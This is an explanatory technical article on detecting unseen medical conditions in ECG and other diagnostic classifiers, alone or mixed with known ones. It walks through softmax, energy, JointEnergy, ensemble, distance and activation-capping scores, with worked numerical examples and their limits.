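# Detecting unseen medical conditions in diagnostic classifiers, alone and mixed with known ones

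## How a classifier meets a condition it was never taught

A diagnostic classifier is a program that takes one medical recording, such as a heart tracing, a photograph of a mole or a slide of tissue, and computes a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Developers choose the list before training the program on thousands of recordings labeled with diagnoses. Some patients have a disease that no training label covers, either alone or alongside one that the classifier handles well. Researchers have developed many methods for picking out these patients' recordings so that a person can read them instead. They call this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input differs in kind from the training data. Here, the relevant difference is a diagnosis missing from the training labels.

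The electrocardiogram (ECG) is a good test case. It records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, often for about ten seconds, and one tracing often carries several diagnoses. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) published 21,837 such tracings with cardiologists' labels in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*. About 24 percent of the tracings (5,158) fall into more than one of five broad diagnostic groups.

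### A fixed list of answers

In *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on recordings from a Chinese research competition. The classifier has no output for heart attack. Its nine outputs are normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a disorganised, irregular rhythm of the upper chambers), first-degree atrioventricular block (slow conduction from the upper to the lower chambers), left bundle branch block, right bundle branch block, premature beats from the upper chambers, premature beats from the lower chambers, and depression and elevation of the ST segment (a stretch of the curve just after each beat's main spike).

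For each tracing the network computes nine raw numbers, called logits, one per condition. In a single-label classifier, which assumes that every recording has exactly one correct answer, a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{9} e^{f_j}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the logit for condition $i$. The denominator adds up all nine terms, so the nine probabilities must sum to one. Suppose a tracing from a patient with an old heart attack produces a logit of −1 for ST elevation and −4 for each of the other eight conditions. All nine logits are low, but softmax still gives ST elevation 72 percent because its logit is well above the others. Adding six to every logit, which makes them 5 and 2, leaves the percentages unchanged because the formula depends only on the differences between logits. Softmax therefore can't distinguish weak evidence for every condition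 from strong evidence for every condition.

A multi-label classifier drops the assumption of a single answer and passes each logit through its own sigmoid function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{1 + e^{f_i}}$$

A sigmoid converts each condition's logit to a probability independently of the others. The logits of −1 and −4 become 27 percent for ST elevation and 2 percent for each of the rest, so with a cut-off at 50 percent the classifier reports no condition. Logits of 5 and 2 would have given 99 and 88 percent. Unlike softmax, the sigmoid preserves the overall level of evidence, and it allows the classifier to report two conditions at once.

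A multi-label classifier can therefore indicate "none of these" by giving a low output for every condition. The ECG system in *Meeting the unmet needs of clinicians from AI systems* (Elul, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2021) had a separate yes-or-no output for each of ten rhythm types, and a "no" from all ten stood for an unknown rhythm. This signal is ambiguous, because all outputs are also low when a classifier misses a known condition such as atrial fibrillation. Nothing guarantees that the outputs will stay low on an unfamiliar disease either, since training never included a penalty for getting that disease wrong. For example, the scar of an old heart attack can leave the ST segment raised, and the output for ST elevation may then be close to one.

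Both designs assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this the closed-world assumption. When it doesn't hold, classifiers often fail with high confidence. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the confidence values on unseen classes as misleading, which is worse for a doctor reading them than if they were merely uninformative.

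### Why nobody can finish the list

Adding conditions to a classifier's training list works for common diseases, but Elul and colleagues judge it "virtually impossible" to train on every condition in existence. Even large collections contain few examples of some conditions. The labels of Wagner and colleagues cover 71 different statements about an ECG, but of the 21,837 tracings, only 14 have second-degree atrioventricular block, 16 have third-degree block and 17 have the label for posterior heart attack. They divide the collection into ten parts for training, tuning and testing, so each part holds one or two examples of such a condition, which is too few to learn from and far too few to measure an error rate.

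A classifier's list of conditions also shrinks when researchers combine datasets. Barandas and colleagues started with competition data that had 111 diagnostic classes. The organisers had selected 27 of these as standard, and the team kept the nine that all three of its data sources shared. A classifier also has no output for a disease that appears after it was trained, such as COVID-19 for a chest X-ray classifier from early 2019.

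Some recent models match images against text, so a user can check for a disease that was absent from training by typing in its name or description. *Diagnosis by Composition* (2026) tested this on radiological images by leaving out one disease at a time. Its method, which matches images with descriptions of visible findings rather than disease names, had the highest detection scores on all six omitted diseases, with statistically significant gains on four. These models still cannot name a disease that neither the developer nor the doctor thinks to ask about. Most ECG classifiers in the research on unknown conditions have fixed outputs, so users cannot query them this way.

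### Three tracings

Three patients come to the clinic that uses the nine-condition classifier. The first has only atrial fibrillation. The second had a heart attack years ago, and the tracing shows its scar but none of the nine conditions ("normal" does not apply because the scar makes the tracing abnormal). The third has both atrial fibrillation and a heart attack scar.

Atrial fibrillation is a known condition because the classifier's training labels included it. The old heart attack was not among those labels, so it is an unknown condition, even though any cardiologist would recognize it. A recording is purely unknown if it shows only unknown conditions, and mixed if it shows at least one known and at least one unknown condition.

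| The tracing shows | Kind of recording | Correct diagnosis from the nine outputs | Flag for an unknown condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | Known conditions only | Atrial fibrillation | No |
| Old heart attack | Purely unknown | None | Yes |
| Both | Mixed | Atrial fibrillation | Yes |

The last row, where a patient has both a known and an unknown condition, is hard even to define as in-distribution or OOD. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, count an input as OOD only if it contains no label from the training data, so this patient is in-distribution. Barandas and colleagues used heart attack as one of their unknown conditions and removed every recording in which a known condition accompanied it. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, withheld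 one broad group of heart disease at a time and treated any tracing that showed the withheld disease as one to reject, whatever else it showed.

These choices change what a good result means. Missing every mixed recording would not lower a detector's score in the first two set-ups, but could lower it substantially in the third. Detectors are also more likely to miss a mixed recording than one with only the unseen condition, because the classifier's output for atrial fibrillation is correctly high, which makes the whole answer look trustworthy.

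### Flagging, naming and catching mistakes

For the patient with both conditions, a good system should flag that something unknown is present and still report the atrial fibrillation. Elul and colleagues list both among the needs of clinicians. The combination is called open-set recognition, which Yang and colleagues define as classifying the known classes accurately while detecting the unknown ones. The usual formulation, however, treats each input as either known or unknown, so a system never has to do both on the same recording, as it does in the clinic. A system that rejects the whole tracing correctly flags the unknown condition but discards the atrial fibrillation diagnosis, which may call for treatment. If it reports only the atrial fibrillation, its report is accurate but omits the heart attack.

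Classifiers also make ordinary errors on recordings that show only known conditions. For example, a classifier may label a faint atrial fibrillation as normal rhythm or assign a premature beat to the wrong chamber. Many systems compute an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the answer is less trustworthy, and doctors would like it to be high for these errors as well as for unseen conditions. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, explain why one score cannot easily do both. Part of a classifier's uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from the data, for instance from noise or from two diseases that look alike. The rest is epistemic, meaning it comes from what the model has not learned, either because the model fits its training data poorly or because the input is unlike anything in that data. A high total can therefore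 mean a hard case of a known disease, a weak model or an unknown disease.

The faint fibrillation that the classifier calls normal gets a high score, and the system sends it to a cardiologist. This counts as a false alarm when the goal is to detect unknown conditions, but it is a success as a safety measure because the classifier was wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues from such cases that the research fields for spotting misclassifications, detecting OOD inputs and withholding doubtful answers share the aim of catching failures, and that researchers should evaluate them together. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) still called joint evaluation under-explored. The case for joint evaluation is sound for a hospital that wants fewer wrong reports from any cause, but the hospital also needs separate figures. A score can do very well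 in a joint test by catching only ordinary errors, without showing whether it detects diseases the classifier was never taught.

### Scores, thresholds and what they cost

Most methods give each recording a number, with higher meaning more suspicious. The usual summary of how well the number works is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unknown case scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. Say two unknown tracings score 0.8 and 0.5, and four known ones score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. That makes eight pairs. The unknown tracing wins in seven of them and loses only where 0.5 meets 0.6, so the AUROC is 7/8, or about 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (Papers also use AUROC for how well a classifier recognises its known diagnoses, which is a different matter.)

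A clinic needs a threshold to act on, which an AUROC does not provide. The clinic rejects every recording that scores above the threshold, which means withholding the classifier's answer and sending the recording to a person. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that rejection means only that the classifier should not interpret the recording, which may still be important and readable.

If a clinic has 1,000 tracings with only known conditions and 100 that show an unknown one, it might lower the threshold until it catches 95 of the 100. If 400 of the known tracings also score above that threshold, the false-positive rate at 95 percent detection is 40 percent. The rejection rate, the share of all tracings that go to a person, is 495 out of 1,100, or 45 percent. With a higher threshold, the clinic might catch only 60 of the unknown cases and reject 100 of the known ones, for a rejection rate of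 about 15 percent.

If there are only 20 unknown cases instead of 100, the AUROC and the false-positive rate stay the same, since neither depends on how common unknown cases are. But at the lower threshold the system now catches 19 unknown cases and still rejects 400 known ones, so fewer than one in twenty of the alarms the cardiologist checks are correct.

Published figures need care because papers follow different conventions. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 percent of the *known* data passes. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, also fixes the share of known data that passes. The "false-positive rate" is then the share of unknown inputs that pass as known. On a collection of everyday photographs, the best score in the comparison by Wang and colleagues had a high AUROC of 0.927, but a third of the unknown images still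 passed as known.

Setting the threshold is a practical problem because nobody has examples of the unseen conditions that will turn up. Barandas and colleagues used a percentile of the uncertainty scores on the training data. A clinic could, for instance, reject any tracing with a higher uncertainty score than 95 percent of the training tracings. Ibrahim and colleagues chose the best rejection rates from the test results, and say that a working system could not do so without labelled data. The choice matters because, in their curves, rejection first removes inputs that the classifier would have got wrong, but past a certain point mostly removes ones it would have got right.

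### Noise, another hospital, another disease

An ECG tracing can look unfamiliar because an electrode slipped or the patient moved, as well as because the patient has an unknown disease. Ibrahim and colleagues tested five detectors both on recordings too noisy to analyse and on withheld heart diseases. Each detector's best AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for noise, but between 0.58 and 0.81 for the withheld diseases, depending on the disease and the detector. The two tests used different ECG collections, so the gap is not an exact measurement, but it is too wide for that difference alone to explain. Good results on noise are therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognise an unseen disease.

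Source shift, a change of hospital, device or population, can be hard to distinguish from a change of diagnosis. Researchers usually call it covariate shift (the inputs look different but the labels stay the same) and call the arrival of a new class semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent, so a recording can show either or both. Source shift alone can worsen a classifier's performance. When Barandas and colleagues tested their nine-condition classifier on recordings from other countries, its AUROC for the same nine diagnoses fell from 0.896 on the Chinese recordings to 0.830 on American ones and 0.734 on German ones.

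Researchers disagree about whether a system should flag source shift. Yang and colleagues regard new classes as the proper target for most purposes, because a good model ought to cope with a new camera, though they allow that high-risk medical uses may call for rejecting anything that deviates from the training data. Gutbrod and colleagues want tests of the ability to detect such shifts, since medical training sets are often too small for a model to generalise well. The stricter policy may be sensible for a hospital, but source shift confounds an experiment on unknown diseases. The heart-attack tracings that Barandas and colleagues used as unknowns are German, and the training data is Chinese. A score that separates these two sets could reflect either the infarct or the equipment, and the only way to find out which is to test tracings of known conditions from the same German source.

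Unknowns also differ in how far they lie from the training data. For the nine-condition classifier, an old heart attack or a thickened heart muscle is a near unknown, because the recording is still an ECG but shows a heart condition outside those nine. A chest X-ray fed to the ECG program by mistake is a far unknown. Far unknowns are generally easier to detect. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that telling retinal photographs from other images may be "relatively straightforward" because medical devices produce such uniform pictures.

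Benchmarks differ on which unknowns count as near and which as far. Gutbrod and colleagues, using a classifier for brain MRI scans, count strokes and tumours as near, along with CT scans of the same patients, and count images of hearts and abdomens as far. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) defines near unknowns more narrowly, as classes left out of training but taken from the same dataset, and counts everything from another dataset as far. This narrower definition is the closest match for the patient with the old heart attack, whose tracing comes from the same machine and clinic as everyone else's.

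## Scores computed from the classifier's own outputs

The search for this patient's heart attack takes the least computation if it uses numbers that the nine-condition classifier already produces. Most of the scores below need a single run of a trained network, while a few need repeated runs or several copies of the network. None needs an example of an unknown disease, but each relies on an assumption about what such a disease does to the network, and these assumptions sometimes contradict one another.

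### Probability and entropy

The oldest score in common use comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It takes the largest softmax probability and treats a low value as a warning:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i$$

The score relies on the assumption, described in *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024), that a classifier spreads probability more evenly over the known classes when an input is unfamiliar. A disease that resembled all nine conditions equally would get 11 percent for each, for a score of 0.89. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same number to look for misclassified inputs, and warned that the raw probability is a misleading measure of confidence because wrong answers often have high values. The score can be useful even when the probabilities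 are inaccurate, because it only has to rank unknown cases above known ones.

Entropy uses the whole set of probabilities instead of only the largest:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one condition has all the probability and reaches its maximum, 3.17 bits for nine conditions, when all are equally probable. Suppose two tracings both have a top probability of 60 percent, so they get the same maximum-probability score. In the first, the other 40 percent goes to a single diagnosis, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. In the second, the remaining eight conditions get 5 percent each, which gives a higher entropy of 2.17 bits, indicating more uncertainty.

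Both scores fail when an unknown disease resembles a known one, as an old scar with a raised ST segment does. They can also fail when it resembles none of the known diseases. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, explain this second failure with a sketch of a function fitted to a narrow band of training data. Outside the band the function keeps rising, and softmax turns its large value into a probability close to one, even though there is no training data there to support it.

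For multi-label classifiers, Barandas and colleagues treat each output as a separate yes-or-no question, compute the score for each one and add up the results. A confident "no" then counts as just as certain as a confident "yes". Suppose the old heart attack produces a logit of −6 for all nine conditions. Each probability is about 0.25 percent, and the nine entropies add up to 0.22 bits. A clear case of atrial fibrillation, with a logit of 5 for that condition and −6 for the other eight, has a total of 0.26 bits. Summed entropy rises when probabilities are borderline, and neither case has any borderline probabilities, so the unknown disease ranks as slightly less suspicious than the clear case of atrial fibrillation.

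### Logits and energy

The largest-logit score, $\max_i f_i$, is based on the opposite assumption, that an unknown disease leaves every output low, so a low score is the warning sign. It clearly separates the two tracings above, which score −6 and 5. In a multi-label classifier, the largest sigmoid probability would rank recordings in the same order, because a sigmoid always rises with its logit. The largest softmax probability can rank them differently, because softmax discards the overall level of the logits.

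Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this level while using every logit:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i/T}$$

The logarithm is natural, and the temperature $T$, a constant that controls how strongly the largest logit dominates, is often set to 1. High energy indicates an unfamiliar input. The earlier heart attack tracing, with a logit of −1 for ST elevation and −4 for each of the other eight conditions, has an energy of 0.66. Adding six to every logit lowers the energy to −5.34, although softmax gives ST elevation 72 percent both times. Liu and colleagues show a similar effect with two real images. A network trained on everyday objects gave a familiar photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

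The two scores are closely related. With $T = 1$,

$$\log \max_i p_i = E(x) + \max_i f_i$$

Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit than unfamiliar ones. The log of the softmax confidence is the sum of these two values, so part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs cancels out. This is the main reason Liu and colleagues consider softmax confidence a poorer score than energy.

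They also argue that ordinary training creates the energy gap. Each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and since the largest logit dominates the sum, the energy of the training data falls overall. This argument holds only in part, because the softmax training loss depends on differences between logits and doesn't fix their overall level. With two classes, a small gradient step on the logits changes $-E$ in proportion to $(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, so the energy falls only once $p$ exceeds one half. Training also doesn't raise the energy of a disease missing from the training data, so a scar that strongly activates the output for ST elevation will have an energy as low as that of a known condition. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use energy on ECGs in *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution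 detection* and acknowledge that it needs refinement when the gap between known and unknown is too small.

### JointEnergy

The energy formula above belongs to a classifier with one correct answer per recording. Wang and colleagues adapted it to multi-label classifiers by computing one term per label and adding the terms:

$$S_{\text{joint}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\left(1 + e^{f_i}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of labels. The sign is reversed compared with energy, so a *high* total means the input is familiar. Each term is close to zero when the logit is strongly negative and close to the logit itself when it is strongly positive, so clearly present conditions raise the total and clearly absent ones barely change it. A plain sum of the logits would work much worse, because eight strong negatives would outweigh one correct positive.

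With −4 for every absent condition, a tracing of atrial fibrillation with a logit of 5 has a total of 5.15. If right bundle branch block is also present with a logit of 5, the total is 10.14. The old heart attack, with −1 for ST elevation, has a total of only 0.46, so it stands out. The largest logit is 5 for both known tracings, and Wang and colleagues criticise that score for discarding the second condition. But the total has a drawback too, because it nearly doubles with the second condition, and a patient with one well-known disease isn't half as familiar as a patient with two. A tracing that mixes atrial fibrillation with an unseen condition also keeps the large atrial fibrillation term, so its total stays high.

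The assumption about the labels becomes visible on multiplying out the formula for two of them, with logits $a$ and $b$:

$$\log(1+e^a) + \log(1+e^b) = \log\left(1 + e^a + e^b + e^{a+b}\right)$$

The four terms on the right stand for neither condition, the first alone, the second alone, and both. JointEnergy is therefore the negative of the ordinary energy of a single-label classifier with one class for each combination of conditions, or 512 classes for nine labels. The logit for "both" is $a + b$, with no correction for how often the two conditions occur together. A tracing with high outputs for both normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation would therefore count as extremely familiar, even though the two exclude each other.

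Wang and colleagues instead derive the score from the joint likelihood of the labels, assuming that the labels are independent given the recording. They say the assumption makes interpretation easier and that the method works without it. According to *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2024), Zhang and Taneva-Popova later found that JointEnergy is the optimal probabilistic approach to the problem, even though it does not exploit dependencies between labels as people first believed it did (*A Theoretical Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Classification*, 2023). This result is less reassuring for heart rhythms that exclude one another, because a contradiction between two outputs is a useful warning and the sum ignores it.

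### Several predictions for one recording

All the scores so far come from one network with fixed weights. Other methods produce several predictions for the same tracing and measure how much they differ. These methods rely on the assumption that training determines the answer for familiar recordings but not for an unknown disease, so slightly different networks will give different answers for the unknown disease.

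Monte Carlo dropout gets the different predictions from a single trained network. Dropout is a common training technique that sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each step, which discourages the network from relying too much on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off when training ends. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They run the same input through the network $T$ times (a number of runs here, not a temperature), with a new random selection of silenced units each time, and average the outputs:

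$$\bar{p}_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_i^{(t)}$$

The average of the $T$ outputs is the prediction, and their spread measures the uncertainty. A network that already has dropout layers needs no retraining, and the runs can be done in parallel. Barandas and colleagues used 15 runs for each ECG.

Gal and Ghahramani justify the procedure by proving that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to many possible functions instead of choosing one. They illustrate it with carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the training data, the ordinary network predicted an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout left on, the predictions were still implausible, but their wide spread indicated that they were uncertain.

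The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which developers often choose without reference to the data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) object to the Bayesian interpretation of dropout on the grounds that a sensible Bayesian answer must depend on the training data. They find it more plausible to see dropout as an average over many networks with shared weights. On that view, its main weakness is that the networks may be too similar. If dozens of units respond to a raised ST segment, switching off a few of them changes little, and every run gives the same wrong diagnosis.

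Lakshminarayanan and colleagues propose an alternative, deep ensembles, which use networks with separate weights. The developer starts several copies of the network, five by default, from different random weights and trains each on the whole dataset in a different random order, using a loss function that rewards accurate probabilities. The original method optionally includes training on slightly distorted inputs. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities.

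The random starting weights matter because many solutions fit a neural network's training data about equally well. Copies of the network that start from different weights tend to reach different solutions, which can give different outputs on inputs unlike the training data. An older technique, bootstrapping, trains each copy on its own random resample of the data. But each resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their results worse. Barandas and colleagues tried both methods on ECGs, training 15 copies of the network for each.

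The members still share their data, labels and usually their architecture. None of the nine training labels separates an old scar from other causes of a raised ST segment, so all 15 members may learn to label any raised segment "ST elevation" and give the scar that label with equal confidence. Adding more members of the same kind would not help. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that even exact Bayesian averaging carries no guarantee when the inputs come from a different domain than the training data.

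### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) distinguish the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that summarises them. Most measures work with predictions from either dropout or an ensemble. The simplest is the variance of the predicted probabilities, which is zero when they are all the same. A more informative measure splits the total uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity in the data) and epistemic uncertainty (what the models haven't learned).

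Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, do this with entropy. Once a particular model has been chosen, doubt about which model is right disappears, and any entropy left in its prediction reflects ambiguity in the data. For one label and $M$ members,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;=\; \text{epistemic}$$

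where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability and $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The difference is the mutual information between the choice of model and the answer, which is how much finding out the right model would reveal about the diagnosis. For several labels, Barandas and colleagues compute each part label by label and add the results, and *VI-PANN* (2024) does the same for sound recordings that carry several labels.

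This example uses an ensemble of three networks and two of the clinic's labels, ST elevation and atrial fibrillation. All three networks assign atrial fibrillation a probability of 2 percent on each tracing below, so only the probability of ST elevation varies.

| Tracing | Probability of ST elevation from each member | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline ST segment | 0.66, 0.66, 0.66 | 1.066 | 1.066 | 0 |
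| Scar on which the members disagree | 0.98, 0.98, 0.02 | 1.066 | 0.283 | 0.783 |
| Scar that all members call ST elevation | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the average probability of ST elevation is 0.66, which has an entropy of 0.925 bits. Atrial fibrillation adds 0.141 bits, for a total of 1.066. A score that uses only the average probabilities cannot distinguish these rows. In the first row each member is uncertain, so subtracting the members' average entropy from the total leaves zero. In the second row each member is confident, with an entropy of 0.141 bits per label, so the subtraction leaves 0.783 bits of disagreement.

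The third row is the dangerous one because all three networks make the same confident mistake and the epistemic score is zero, as it would be for a textbook case of ST elevation. This is a limit of the formula as well as of the ensemble. The aleatoric part can't be negative, so the epistemic part can't exceed the total, and a confident average always means a low epistemic score.

Summing the entropy of each label also ignores how the labels constrain one another. Suppose a tracing shows either normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation, and the classifier gives each a probability of 50 percent. The sum is 2 bits because it counts "neither" and "both" as possible, but with only two possible outcomes the uncertainty is 1 bit. The sum can also be too low. If the classifier gives both rhythms 99 percent, the sum is only 0.16 bits, although the two answers contradict each other.

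*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) calls the entropy-based split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty principled and popular, but notes that critics fault it for violating certain theoretical axioms. *JUCAL* (2026) argues that epistemic uncertainty should be very high or even maximal when the models express complete ignorance, with every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely for a label. But the average entropy is then 0.72 bits out of a total of 1, so the formula assigns only 0.28 bits to the epistemic part. That part reaches the full 1 bit only when half the members are certain of "yes" and half are certain of "no".

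Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and its input features. For example, two diseases that look identical in a single-lead tracing from a watch may be easy to separate with the twelve leads of a hospital ECG. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) still uses mutual information, citing its practical success, but accepts that the two kinds often cannot be cleanly separated. A high epistemic score is therefore best read as disagreement between these particular models. Possible causes include an unknown disease and a rare form of a known one.

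### Distances between internal features

A network reduces each recording to a list of numbers, often several hundred, called features, before it computes logits. Distance scores compare the features $h(x)$ of a new recording, usually taken from the last layer before the logits, with those of the training recordings. These scores rely on an unknown disease producing features far from those in the training data.

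The Mahalanobis score treats the features of each class as a cloud with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. It uses the cloud's centre $\mu_c$ and a matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that describes how widely the features spread in each direction:

$$D(x) = \min_c \,(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

This score is the squared distance to the nearest class centre, measured relative to the features' usual spread in each direction. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A tracing 2 units from the centre scores 1 in the first direction and 16 in the second. The central assumption is that a Gaussian distribution for each class fits the features well, as *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found the score weak on a network with 1,000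 classes and attributed this to the difficulty of fitting so many distributions.

Even with only nine conditions, multi-label data can make an unusual combination of known conditions look like an unknown one. For example, an ECG tracing with both atrial fibrillation and right bundle branch block belongs to two clusters, and its features may lie near neither centre.

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about shape. It measures the distance from the new recording to its $k$-th closest training recording:

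$$D_k(x) = \lVert h(x) - h_{(k)}(x) \rVert$$

In exchange, it requires storing and searching the training features and choosing $k$. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), which applies such scores to brain signals from people imagining movements, describes a check that needs no unknown examples. For each familiar test recording and each $k$, the check tests whether the $k$-th neighbour belongs to the same class.

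Both scores also have a deeper weakness, because they rely on a network trained only to separate its nine labels. An old heart attack, for example, often leaves unusually deep downward waves, called Q waves, at the start of the main spike. If these waves don't help with any of the nine diagnoses, the network may discard them, and the tracing's features may then fall among those of healthy patients. Changing the distance formula can't fix this, because the information is no longer in the features. The scores can also react to differences unrelated to disease, such as a new recording device.

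*MM++* (2026) describes several recent refinements that address parts of this. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to broad background data, so a recording scores high only if it is farther from its class than from data in general. Mahalanobis++ first scales every feature list to the same overall magnitude, so the strength of the activations no longer affects the score. *MM++* combines the last layer with several earlier ones and measures one distance over all of them.

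*Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) also uses earlier layers, but doesn't assume that the raw features are Gaussian. It leaves the classifier unchanged and fits a normalising flow to features from all five stages of the network. A normalising flow is a second, reversible network that learns to turn a complicated distribution into a simple one, so researchers can calculate how probable a new input's features are. The method was applied to MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. Earlier layers are a sensible place to look for the missing Q waves because they may still hold details that later layers have dropped, but they also hold more irrelevant information. Sun and colleagues found that familiar and unfamiliar photographs looked more alike in early layers, which mostly respond to simple patterns such as edges.

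### Capping extreme activations

Sun and colleagues noticed a different pattern in the last layer before the logits. On familiar photographs, the average activation was nearly the same from unit to unit. On unfamiliar ones it varied much more, and a few units reached very high values. These few can push a logit up and make the energy look low. ReAct, short for rectified activations, limits every unit to a maximum value $c$ before the network computes its logits:

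$$\bar{h}_j(x) = \min(h_j(x),\, c)$$

The energy score then uses the new logits. For example, if a logit is the plain sum of three units and the cap is $c = 1$, a familiar tracing with activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 keeps its logit of 2.3. The logit of an unfamiliar tracing with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 6.0 drops from 6.3 to 1.3. Without the cap, the unfamiliar tracing would have looked more familiar than the first.

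Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages from the training data, may partly explain this pattern. These averages don't fit unfamiliar inputs. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with averages from the unfamiliar images themselves, the extreme values disappeared. But networks with other kinds of normalisation showed a similar pattern, so this can't be the whole cause. Sun and colleagues also show mathematically that the cap lowers unfamiliar activations more than familiar ones if the unfamiliar ones vary more and have a longer upper tail, but they assume this pattern rather than explain it.

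ReAct fails when an unknown disease produces no extreme values. If a scar activates the units for ST elevation at an ordinary strength, the cap doesn't change those activations. A cap that is too low also removes real evidence for known conditions. Sun and colleagues usually set the cap so that 90 percent of activations on familiar data fall below it. They note that a system can apply the cap when computing the warning score and diagnose from the original activations.

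Yu and colleagues combined energy with ReAct for ECGs. They tried caps at every fifth percentile of the activations on known conditions and picked the best using a test set that contained both known and unknown heart conditions. This tuned the cap to the same diseases the method is supposed to discover, an advantage a clinic wouldn't have. For their main photograph experiments, Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of random noise, which requires no unknown classes. It is doubtful that noise is a good stand-in for an unfamiliar heart disease, because noisy ECGs are much easier to detect than withheld diagnoses.

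## Methods that are trained to recognise the unfamiliar

The scores described so far depend on the features the classifier learned for sorting recordings into its nine diagnoses, and those features may not include the Q waves of an old heart attack. A developer can instead change how the classifier is trained, or train a second network only to separate familiar recordings from unfamiliar ones. This takes more work than computing a score from a finished classifier, and some versions need data that a clinic may not have.

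### A yes or no for every condition

The smallest change is to give each condition its own yes-or-no output and treat a "no" from all of them as an unknown condition. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) explains that each output is trained to distinguish its own class from the other classes in the training data, so it can reject an unfamiliar input independently of the others. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) bases its rejection rule on the combined decisions of several such networks.

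The ECG system of Elul and colleagues follows this all-negative rule. Two of its ten outputs are for rhythms that look normal, one for healthy people and the other for patients whose rhythm disorder comes and goes and is absent from the segment being analysed. An all-negative result therefore means that the tracing looks neither healthy nor like any disease on the list. Without these two outputs, the system would report an unknown condition in healthy people, because their tracings show no atrial fibrillation, premature beats or other listed disease, and every disease output would correctly be negative.

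An all-negative result can also mean that the classifier missed a rhythm it was trained on. Elul and colleagues set each output's threshold to give a false positive on at most 1 percent of validation segments. At that setting, the output for atrial fibrillation detected only 56 percent of the test segments that contained it. Suppose the classifier is given 1,000 segments with atrial fibrillation alone and 100 with only an unlisted rhythm, such as a pacemaker rhythm. If no other output is positive by mistake, 440 of the first group and at most 100 of the second will be all-negative. More than four in five reports of an "unknown rhythm" would then be cases of atrial fibrillation, which the system was trained to recognise.

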